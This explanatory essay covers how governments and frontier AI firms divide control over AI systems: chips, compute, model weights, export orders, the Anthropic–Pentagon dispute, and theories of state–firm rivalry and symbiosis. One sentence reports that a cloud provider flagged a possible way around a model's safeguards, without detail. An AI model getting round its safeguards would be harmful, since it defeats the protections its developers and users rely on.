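# How governments and frontier AI firms share and contest control of AI

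## What governments and AI firms each control

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, but governments control much of what those companies need to build and sell them. Frontier AI firms develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Governments write the laws that apply to these firms, approve their buildings, buy their products and decide whether foreigners may have those products. Control over an AI system means the power to decide whether and how it is built, released, used and shut down. Several parties can share that power, including some that don't own the system. Scholars and officials disagree about whether firms and states are rivals for authority or partners, or whether one side has captured the other, but any answer depends on what each side controls.

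### The case of Claude

The American firm Anthropic owns Claude, a family of general-purpose models. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, largely through other companies' platforms. The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector* describes an arrangement in which Claude runs inside software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, on Amazon's cloud servers. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the US seizure of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro through this arrangement, but that it played no meaningful role in the raid.

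Anthropic kept some control over the military's use of Claude through a usage restriction, a contractual limit on what a customer may do with an AI firm's model. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

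The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, the Defense Secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. This is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain federal contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action on 25 September 2026, so the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

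Meanwhile, another part of the US government restricted Anthropic's newer models through an export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The government lifted the restriction some weeks later.

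### From chips to users

Frontier AI depends on specialised chips. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual survey of the field. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost every leading design, which makes it a chokepoint, a point in a network or supply chain that others must pass through and whose holder can cut them off. Firms own the designs and the factories, though the US government has taken a stake in a few, such as the chipmaker Intel. The government has a longer-standing power to block exports. When it limited sales to China, Nvidia and its rival AMD designed chips that complied with the rules, such as Nvidia's H20. The limits do not fully determine which chips China has, because some are smuggled in. Epoch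 AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China.

The chips need electricity and land. Stanford HAI put the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In the United States, most of the land and much of the power supply are privately owned, but large data centres need approval from county and city bodies as well as from Washington. A project abroad may need the cooperation of two governments. The 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi is on Emirati land and depends on American chips, which Washington can withhold.

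Data centres belong mostly to hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres on a global scale and rent out computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Hardware can pass through several companies before it reaches the AI firm that uses it. In one plan that Epoch AI recorded for a site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle was to lease the machines and pass them on to Microsoft, which would rent them to OpenAI. Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, describe the dominant cloud companies as a "choke point" in the political economy as a whole, and trace how their business went from needing few physical assets to needing a great many.

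In cloud computing, the state is a customer as much as a regulator. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Amazon announced in late 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure for US government customers, Asia Times reported. The government can award or withhold such contracts, and it decides which facilities are secure enough for secret data.

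The data centre produces a trained model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to improve the model's outputs, and the final numbers determine how the model turns any input into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking the people who trained it, so firms consider carefully whether to release them. For 45 of 95 notable models in 2025, firms offered access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on someone else's servers without receiving the weights. Other developers published their weights for anyone to download.

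How much control a government has over a model depends heavily on whether the firm keeps it behind an API or publishes its weights. A government can order a firm to close an API to foreigners, as the June directive did, but it can do little about weights that people in many countries have already copied. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

Deployment, the last step, puts the model in front of users. A firm can sell access directly or through a hyperscaler's cloud or a software company like Palantir. The state mostly doesn't interfere with sales to ordinary customers, but it controls which firms can supply its own agencies. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon can also admit a firm's competitors. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that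 in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks, and left Anthropic out.

### How many firms, and how much public money

Epoch AI's survey of computing power covers five leading developers, all American or American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It measures their capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 run from 615,000 units for SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million for OpenAI, but the ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. By number of notable models released in 2025, however, the Chinese firm Alibaba, with 11, was close to Google, with 12, and behind OpenAI, with 19. Companies on their own produced 87 of that year's 95 notable models, and universities on their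 own produced one.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). OpenAI, which rents most of its computing power, has committed about $50 billion to it for the year.

In the United States, public spending on AI is small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at roughly $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. That twelve-year total is about 7% of the $285.9 billion in private investment that went into American AI in 2025 alone.

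Federal buying has since risen steeply. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 contracts dated between September 2023 and March 2026 and found $7.2 billion in committed funds. The contracts have a maximum value of $91.8 billion, almost 99% of it for defence, but agencies may never spend that much. The count includes only contracts whose descriptions mention AI, so it probably misses AI that agencies buy as part of something else.

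China is harder to classify. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) estimates that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. A low public share is more characteristic of the United States than of countries in general.

### The decisions that make up control

Owning a model does not settle every question of who controls it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes four kinds of control: custody of a system, authority to release it, power to admit users, and the final say over its use. Seizing a company outright is only the most extreme way for a government to take control. In the United States, the main decisions are currently divided roughly as follows.

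| Decision | Who usually takes it | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a model | The firm, within the computing power it owns or can rent | Slow or refuse permits; restrict chip exports to sites abroad |
| Whether to release it | The firm | Ask for early access or a delay; issue an export order |
| Who gets access | The firm, along with any cloud company that hosts the model | Shut out foreign nationals; grant or refuse security clearances |
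| What uses to allow | The firm, through its training and its contracts | Legislate; as a buyer, demand wider terms or go elsewhere |
| When to update it or switch it off | Whoever runs the copy in question | Run its own copy and test each replacement; order a firm to suspend access |

No American firm needs a federal licence to train or release a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement under which firms can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The export order against Anthropic came the same month, which suggests that the government can do more than the formal rules describe. Cloud companies also have some influence over release. Public reporting cited by The Cairo Review suggests that Amazon alerted officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards before the government acted.

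Whoever runs a copy of a model usually has the power to switch it off. In June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for its customers worldwide, but it could not have done the same to the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment there. Anthropic also cannot secretly change a model through an update, because each new version completely replaces the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before operational use.

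The firm still has influence because it trained the model. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), its September appeals ruling, the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself and that these have stopped the model from doing things government users asked it to do. The California court had examined one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

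The two courts applied different statutes and reached opposite results, but their descriptions of the technology are more compatible than their conclusions. A firm can lose all access to a model on delivery and still have decided, months earlier, what the model will refuse. How much that earlier decision matters depends on how well the buyer's tests can detect its effects. The California judge noted that the Pentagon's record never explained why testing would be inadequate. The appeals court majority thought it was reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design.

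### The contrast with nuclear weapons

The United States built its first nuclear weapons on different terms. From 1942 the Army ran the Manhattan Project with federal money. Private companies did much of the work, and DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford. But the government owned the plant, the plutonium and the bombs, so DuPont could not sell the plutonium to anyone else or restrict how the Army used it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a federal commission a monopoly over fissionable material and made information about weapons design secret by default.

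Investors and customers funded frontier AI, and the armed forces came later, as one buyer among many. A bomb has one lawful customer, whereas OpenAI serves around a billion people, and much the same underlying technology goes to schoolchildren, banks and generals. A commercial market of that size can pay for development without the state, so a firm can turn down a government contract, though what it loses by doing so depends on its bargaining power. Pope Leo XIV described the broader historical change in his 2026 encyclical on AI, which Fried quotes: in the past "it was largely up to the State to guide and direct innovation."

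Government and university laboratories ran many of the leading early AI supercomputers, such as Summit in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity then rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity also grew during this period, by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

Although the firms are privately funded, they still rely on governments for chips, power, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in what a state would want to guard. A stolen weapon design is of limited use without the reactors and processing plants needed to produce plutonium. Training a frontier model takes a facility about as visible as those plants, but the result is a file that a thief can copy and run with far less hardware than training required.

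### Other terms

Arguments over which side has the upper hand rely on some further vocabulary.

- Hybrid control is an arrangement in which a state and a private firm each hold some of the decisions over the same AI system.
- Mutual dependence is a relation in which each side would lose something it values, and could not quickly replace, if the other withdrew.
- An outside option is what a party would have left if it stopped dealing with the other.
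- Infrastructural capture is the condition of a state that can no longer carry out core tasks without systems that private firms own and run.
- Soft nationalisation means growing state control over AI firms through rules, contracts and access rights while the firms stay in private ownership.
- State steering means directing private firms through finance, procurement, standards and informal guidance, without owning them or commanding each decision.
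- Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to make and enforce its own choices about the digital systems on which it relies.

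## Theories of rivalry: AI firms as competitors to the state

Some scholars think the largest technology firms have begun to compete with governments for authority, as well as lobbying and obeying them. They describe these firms as exercising a form of sovereignty, the power to make and enforce rules that a state normally claims for itself within its borders. The idea predates ChatGPT and most of the firms it now covers.

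### Strange's test for authority

In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), the political economist Susan Strange argued that governments were losing authority over the world economy. She thought their growing intervention in citizens' lives disguised this loss. Some authority had passed to other bodies, including companies, and some had gone to nobody, because markets had outgrown government supervision and no one else had taken over governments' former duties. The United States was her main example of a state that had kept a great deal of power.

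In the chapter *Authority beyond the state*, Strange proposed judging authority by its outcomes, so that one test could cover bodies as different as an accountancy partnership and a crime syndicate. By this test, a body has authority over people when it changes the choices open to them. A mafia boss or a chief executive mostly does this directly, through relational power, by giving orders. A banker mostly does it indirectly, through structural power, by deciding who gets credit and therefore who can open a business.

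Frontier AI firms have structural power by this test. When Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a request, an official who types that request has one option fewer, even though nobody at the company gave the official an order. But a government that blocks chip exports also has structural power by this test, so the test can't show which would prevail in a conflict. Strange also thought that only some private authorities were rivals of the state. She placed them on a continuum from the Mafia, which undermines the state, to the big accountancy firms, which support it by working with it.

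### The technopolar thesis

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, summarised the best-known version of the argument, which he had just published in *Foreign Affairs* as "The Technopolar Moment" (2021). Analysts call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to how many states dominate it. In a technopolar world, companies are among the poles. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

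1. Technology firms created digital space and set its rules.
2. Governments have limited power there, because they mostly wield power over physical territory.
3. A growing share of political, economic and private life takes place in digital space, and governments themselves rely on services that the firms provide.
4. So the largest firms are geopolitical actors in their own right, and not simply instruments of their home states.

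GZERO Media's *The next great game* divides the rules in the first premise into two kinds: algorithms, which determine what happens on a platform, and terms and conditions, which determine who can take part.

Bremmer's main evidence came from the days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and the payment companies PayPal and Stripe cut him off. Amazon, Apple and Google banished Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. None of these companies acted on a government's instructions. Bremmer also pointed out that Microsoft, rather than the National Security Agency, first discovered and cut off the Russian hackers who had broken into US agencies the year before. Earlier corporate giants such as the East India Company also had enormous influence, but he thought they ultimately worked through governments and in physical space.

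The second premise is the weakest, and Bremmer partly conceded this. States' laws create corporations, and the servers, money and staff behind digital space are on some state's territory. States therefore "do have levers", he wrote, and the open question is whether they can and will use them. That is a more modest claim than saying that firms are sovereign. In the Capitol episode, firms acted where the government had given no order, so it does not show that they can defy an order and get away with it.

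Bremmer sorted the firms into three types by their aims and matched each to a future that would suit it. Globalists, such as Apple, want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere. They would do best if firms took control of digital space from governments and ran it across borders. National champions align with a home government and would prosper in a technological cold war in which Washington and Beijing each reasserted control over a fragmented internet. Techno-utopians, led by founders such as Elon Musk, expect technology to make the nation-state obsolete and hope that a technological elite will provide the public goods that governments once did.

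### From rivalry to fusion

Four years later, in *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) concluded that none of the three futures had arrived, but that several of his predictions had held. The firms had kept gaining power, as Musk showed when he refused to extend Starlink satellite coverage for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. As Bremmer had expected, governments had fought back with new EU laws on digital markets and services and with American antitrust cases, though he thought these did little to reduce the firms' power. Trade barriers had hurt globalists like Apple, while national champions like Microsoft and Palantir were thriving.

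Bremmer had not foreseen that some of the techno-utopians would stop trying to escape the state and instead try to take it over. One reason he gives is that social networks grew up with little government involvement, but AI, aerospace and quantum computing need state backing to reach a large scale, so influence in Washington became much more valuable. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and gained access to agencies' data. Bremmer called this a "leveraged buyout" of the government. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he described the danger as a "hybrid Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state, in which public institutions serve a narrow technological elite. He saw the United States moving that way, while in China the party-state had brought its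 technology firms fully under control. Europe and most other countries were under pressure to align with one or the other.

The merger that Bremmer described would change the theory a great deal, because a firm and a government that merge are no longer rivals, and the losers are voters, competing firms and other countries. Bremmer had warned that the merger might fray, and it soon did. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, about two weeks after Bremmer's article appeared, and within days he was feuding with Trump in public. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) takes Musk's dependence on the president's whims as a sign of how limited such personal power is. The export order of June 2026 also showed that, at least for an American company, Bremmer was wrong to write that AI companies alone determine how, where and by whom their models are used.

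The rivalry thesis still appears in newer work on AI. *Digital Disintegration* (2025) places the authority of leading AI firms "outside state control" and attributes it to their command of advanced chips, computing power and foundational models. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private firms are writing the rules of the AI era, and Bremmer (2026), in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, complains that almost nobody is governing the technology. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues more specifically that the frontier labs hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the understanding of their strengths and weaknesses. A government without that knowledge can still forbid a model's release, but it may need the firm's help to decide whether to do so.

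### The case for the state

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, argued in 2021 that states would probably prevail over technology companies. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes his argument at length. In an emergency, Walt wrote, people turn to their government and not to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time. Only states may lawfully use force, and governments gave companies the legal privileges they depend on, including limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, and Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Chinese firm Huawei suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

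States seldom need force against a company, because they also have courts. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon retaliated, for example, the company asked federal judges for protection. One court ruled for it and another against it, and in both cases one part of the state was deciding what another part could do. Anthropic had no comparable authority of its own to appeal to.

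The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* notes that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, but companies cannot do the same to governments. Companies also do little of a state's work, such as building roads, paying pensions and raising armies. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* directly challenges Bremmer's argument, calling the claim that corporations will surpass states "overblown".

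Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, argues in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, a 2022 reply to Bremmer, that people underestimate how far capital depends on the state. He is reversing the Marxist idea that the state depends on capital because it needs investment. The United States limited chip exports to China even though this harmed Apple and Intel. Beijing was prepared to see TikTok shut down rather than let its Chinese owner sell it to an American company. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and afterwards had to stay on good terms with European regulators.

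In the forum that Atal and colleagues organised, Drezner later compared how long the largest corporations and national economies keep their rank. None of the ten largest corporations by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one of the ten largest in 2000 was. Eight of the ten largest national economies of 1980 were still in the top ten, as were all ten from 2000. This is good evidence that a particular firm's position is fragile, but weaker evidence about firms as a class, because when one company displaces another, the power may stay in private hands.

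Taxation is a harder case for defenders of the state. American technology companies shift profits between countries to reduce their tax bills, and even rich countries with capable bureaucracies struggle to tax them. An international agreement in 2021 was meant to help, but Atal and colleagues report that the Trump administration withdrew from it in early 2025 and threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations affected American technology firms. A country's failure to tax Google may therefore reflect the power of the US government as much as the power of the company.

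Much of the argument for state primacy applies mainly to the most powerful governments. Walt's and Drezner's best examples involve the United States, China or the EU, and few other governments could stop Huawei from buying chips. Ross Douthat argues in his Straits Times column, *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), that if American models spread throughout the world's economies, the US government will control the on-off switch. The fact that states can still overrule firms is therefore little comfort to most countries, because a foreign government holds that power.

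Lucía Bosoer made a similar reply to Strange in *Between retreat and return*, thirty years after Strange's book. She accepts that technology companies have acquired great structural power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 65% of the world's cloud market in 2024. Strange had observed that companies kept what amounted to embassies in Brussels and Washington, and now governments also send diplomats to the companies. Denmark appointed the first technology ambassador in 2017, and the EU's diplomatic service followed with an office in 2022. Even so, Bosoer sees no clear sign that the state is retreating. Dependence on a few companies has led governments around the world to demand digital sovereignty. The United States is among the few that haven't, arguably because most of the companies are American and close to its government. Bosoer thinks the Anthropic dispute shows that this closeness has limits,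 and that firms that strengthen their home state abroad may also challenge it at home.

A government can also win a confrontation with an AI firm without getting what it wants, since banning a model or breaking up its developer does not give the government a better model. The legal scholar Anu Bradford treats technology regulation as a contest among three sovereign powers. A reviewer in Lawfare suggests that powerful private actors may be changing the rules of that contest, and so questions whether they should be treated only as things that states regulate.

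### Why market value is a poor measure of power

People who see firms as rivals of states often compare a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Bosoer does too, noting that Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026. Only a few countries have a GDP that large.

GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in one year. A company's market value is a stock, the amount investors would pay today for all of its expected future profits, as The Financial Express' *Why does the US stock market exceed GDP* explains. Comparing the two is like comparing the price of one family's house with another family's annual salary.

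A simple formula from finance shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a company pays out all its profits, and that they grow at a steady rate forever. Its value is then

V = E / (r − g)

where E is next year's profit, r is the annual return that investors require and g is the growth rate. With a profit of $100 billion, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the company is worth $2.5 trillion. If investors come to expect growth of 5.5% instead, it is worth $4 trillion. The company has gained $1.5 trillion in value without producing anything more that year, while a country's GDP rises only when it produces more or its prices go up.

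Revenue is an annual flow, but it isn't comparable to GDP either, because GDP counts only value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. *Comparing Companies to Nations* (2017) uses the example of Walmart, which had $485.9 billion in revenue. Much of that went to its suppliers. Walmart's operating income was $22.8 billion, and its operating expenses, which include wages, were a little over $100 billion. Even if all of those expenses counted as value added, operating income and expenses together would be only about a quarter of revenue.

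Staffan Canback's *Comparing Country and Company Size* uses his firm's commercial database to compare companies and countries by value added. By that measure, Amazon is the largest American company and would rank 63rd among countries in 2025, slightly above Finland but well below the great powers.

Even a correct ranking of states and firms by economic size would reveal little about who can make whom do what. Finland can tax and conscript its residents, while Amazon can do neither. Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon came from the limits in its contract and its model, and had little to do with its size. Strange asks whose choices a body can change, which is a better test of power than economic size.

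### What rivalry theories predict

If firms and states really are competing for authority, three kinds of behaviour should be common.

If AI firms rival the state, they should sometimes defy governments openly. Firms do refuse government requests and threaten to leave markets. Atal and colleagues note that American platforms gained leverage over Australia's media law by threatening to pull out. But refusing to sell something or leaving a market is usually legal, so a stronger test is whether a firm disobeys a binding order from a government that can punish it. Anthropic did not act like a sovereign in June 2026, when it complied with the export order by switching off the two models for all its customers. Apple also complied when the Chinese government asked it to remove a Koran app.

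If AI firms are rivals to the state, they should also relocate to escape its control or try to found territories of their own. Some technology investors openly want this. Praxis, a company backed by Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, has tried to buy Greenland, but its founder reported that "they do not want to be bought". In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies that bought enough land set up their own courts, taxes and school districts, but dropped the plan after a public outcry. SpaceX got further with Starbase, its company town in Texas, but the town is still subject to American law. Moving abroad would be harder still for a frontier AI firm, because Washington can withhold the chips a new site would need. Companies that have moved operations have often done so because of governments. Apple, for example, shifted some production from China to India and Vietnam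 as relations between Washington and Beijing worsened.

The third prediction is that firms and states gain power only at each other's expense. This fits a dispute over who sets the limits on a military model, because the Pentagon and Anthropic can't both make the final decision. It fits much less well when a firm and its home government want the same thing from a third party. In 2025 the US ambassador to the Gambia pressed a minister there to license Starlink, with an implied threat of cuts to American aid. SpaceX stood to gain a market, and Washington was using its own influence to help. Even if the Gambia lost some authority, the United States lost none to SpaceX.

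## Theories of symbiosis: governments and firms strengthening each other

When the American ambassador pressed the Gambia to license Starlink, both the US government and the company stood to gain. The sociologist Talcott Parsons called this collective power, which parties gain over outsiders by cooperating. He contrasted it with distributive power, which one party can gain only at another's expense. In Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), the economist Cecilia Rikap applies the distinction to the US government and the largest technology companies. The two sides can dispute how to divide the gains and still both benefit from cooperating.

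Several theories of how states and technology firms relate rely on some form of collective power. They differ on how evenly the two sides share the gains and whether the state could still end the arrangement.

### Hybrid sovereignty and the East India Company

In *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, Swati Srivastava, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that states have never produced sovereign power alone. She uses the term Idealized Sovereignty for the doctrine that one supreme, indivisible public authority rules. Lived Sovereignty is her term for governing in practice, which usually involves both public and private bodies. She thinks both are real and constantly interfere with each other.

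One of her modern cases is Blackwater, a security company that guarded American diplomats in Iraq. By 2007 the United States had about 190,000 contractors and 160,000 soldiers there, so it could do much more than it could with its army alone. But the law was unclear about who was responsible for the contractors. When a drunk Blackwater employee shot dead a guard of Iraq's vice president in 2006, the company fired him and sent him home, and he faced no charges.

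Srivastava sorts such relations into three types by how formal and how public they are. She derived them from the history of the English East India Company, and *Hybrid Sovereign Empire in the English East India Company* (2022), a chapter of her book, finds all three there.

| Type of hybrid relation | The Company's version | The problem it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual: formal and public | Negotiated charters; forced loans to the state | Nobody is clearly accountable |
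| Institutional: informal and partly public | Directors who sat in Parliament; lobbying | Outsiders have no say |
| Shadow: informal and hidden | Side payments; a Secret Committee | The public loses trust |

The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter to trade with Asia. Later charters let it raise its own troops and mint its own money. A voyage to Asia took about five months, and delegation let the Crown pursue distant trade and conquest without financing or directing them. In 1757 the Company conquered Bengal, and in 1765 it obtained the right to tax 10 million people there, about twice the population of England. By then each side relied on the other's authority. In 1769 the Crown asked the Company to give a royal naval commander a vote on its councils in India. The directors refused, but they let him take part in decisions on war and peace when the King's forces were involved.

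Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) draws on the records of all 16,740 meetings that directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. She counted the directors' discussions of sovereign rights from 1750 to 1775, including those that never used the word "sovereign". The count rose around peace negotiations with rival powers and was highest in 1773, when Parliament tightened its control of the Company. In 1698 the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but by the early 1770s they spoke only of rights. Srivastava concludes that they had come to see the Company's authority as its own rather than as a favour from the Crown. She may be right, but directors fighting a regulator had good reason to talk about rights whatever they believed.

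Parliament slowly took power back from the East India Company. When the Company needed a £1.5 million bailout in 1773, Parliament used the occasion to install a governor-general in India. In 1784 it added six commissioners to supervise the Company. The Company stopped trading in 1833 and handed India over to the British government in 1858.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon would count as contractual hybridity, and it raised the same problem of who is accountable for what. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Srivastava predicts that states will try to control AI companies and also govern through them. This makes sense of policies that look contradictory. The EU, for example, both restricts and subsidises AI firms, and it wants a "European sovereign cloud" that she thinks it can only build with American companies.

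Ng (2023), reviewing *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, objected that Srivastava defines sovereign functions so broadly that even Amnesty International appears to exercise sovereign power. Ng also objected that all of her cases involve work outside the home state's borders, and that she skips the end of the East India Company's rule after the Indian uprising of 1857. Srivastava's *Response to Joel Ng's Review of Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* accepts that the definition is loose and defends this as a choice. Because people disagree about what a sovereign should do, she examines how public and private bodies organise violence, markets and rights instead of starting from a fixed list. She chose organisations that work across borders because that is where it is least clear how power becomes authority.

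This explains her method, but Ng's complaint is still reasonable. If nearly every contract between a state and a firm counts as hybrid sovereignty, then both cooperation and conflict confirm the theory. The theory helps correct the habit of treating every private contractor as a sign of the state's decline, but it can't be used to predict whether the Pentagon or Anthropic will get its way.

### State platform capitalism

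Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler make a more testable claim in *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism* (2023). They argue that the United States and China compete by recruiting other countries to rival national "stacks". A stack is everything beneath a digital service, from cables and chips to data centres and software. The firms that hold a stack together are platforms, such as Amazon and Alibaba, which connect buyers, sellers and developers and set the rules for their dealings with each other.

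Suppose a foreign city puts its traffic system on a firm's cloud platform. The city's data and staff training gradually come to fit that platform, and switching becomes expensive. The firm's home government now has potential influence in a place where it has no legal authority. In return, that government can offer the firm contracts, cheap finance and protection from foreign regulators.

The evidence in Rolf and Schindler's *State Platform Capitalism* (2025) is mostly cases in which governments and firms both gained. The American platforms have research budgets that Washington can't match. A Pentagon unit found that they outspent the top defence contractors on research and development by 11 to 1, and the $45 billion Google spent in 2024 was about five times the whole budget of the National Science Foundation. The firms gain from diplomacy, as when President Trump, touring the Middle East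 in May 2025, announced well over $200 billion in data-centre deals involving OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and others. A Chinese example is Alibaba's work in Kuala Lumpur, which started with cloud computing and logistics and later included City Brain, a system that manages traffic and helps goods through customs. Rolf and Schindler think that American strategists worry less that Malaysia might misuse the system than that Chinese technology will become part of the country's infrastructure.

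They concede that states and their platforms have conflicts, but call these "closer to footnotes than headlines". That is hard to accept, even on their own evidence. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market debut of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly attacked the state-dominated banking system. Regulators then fined other platforms, and the government banned for-profit tutoring platforms. The US administration promoted American AI in the Gulf, but a year later it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, hindering the firm's expansion abroad. Such fights may settle the terms of the alliance and let expansion resume, as it did in China, but that would make them a large part of how the alliance works.

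The national stacks are also less complete than the theory implies. In 2020 the first Trump administration launched the Clean Network, a campaign to get other countries to drop Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Many governments endorsed it, but fewer gave up their Chinese equipment. Rolf and Schindler also find that most cities assemble their "smart city" systems piece by piece from American, Chinese and local suppliers. A customer who mixes suppliers has not really joined any one national stack, though each added system may make it harder to leave.

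### Weaponised interdependence

A government could also use a platform's position much more bluntly. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this weaponised interdependence. Their theory starts from the shape of global networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs because hubs are efficient. If 100 banks want to exchange messages directly, every pair needs its own link, which makes

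100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links.

Connecting every pair of 100 banks directly takes 4,950 links, but connecting them all through one central exchange takes only 100. Whoever runs the exchange can then observe the traffic and shut out any bank, and a state with legal power over the exchange can demand that it do either. Farrell and Newman call the power to observe the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate, and the power to shut banks out the chokepoint effect.

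American technology firms have supplied examples of each. The files that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contained evidence that Google, Apple, Facebook and others gave the National Security Agency (NSA) access to data for surveillance abroad. Common Wealth reports that Microsoft more recently suspended the email account of the International Criminal Court prosecutor investigating Israel, to comply with an American executive order. Rikap interprets the June 2026 order against Anthropic in the same way, since it turned a company's lead in frontier models into something Washington could withhold from foreigners.

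The argument fits best when the firm at the hub does what its government wants, and firms sometimes don't. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails under an American warrant because they were on a server in Ireland. It won in a federal appeals court in 2016. Two years later Congress, with Microsoft's support, extended the law to data that American companies store abroad, and prosecutors got a new warrant. By resisting, Microsoft gained several years and some influence over the new rules, but the government ended up with clearer powers than before.

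A firm can legally weaken the panopticon effect by making itself unable to read its users' messages. In 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting its messages so that only the sender and the recipient could read them. A government can still ask WhatsApp who wrote to whom, but the company has no readable messages to hand over.

A chokepoint is harder to resist, because to do so the firm would have to keep serving a customer after its own government told it to stop. The police can reach its offices, bank accounts and executives. Anthropic complied in June, as most companies would. Governments don't always need a formal order. Rolf and Schindler recall that Amazon, under pressure from Washington, stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents.

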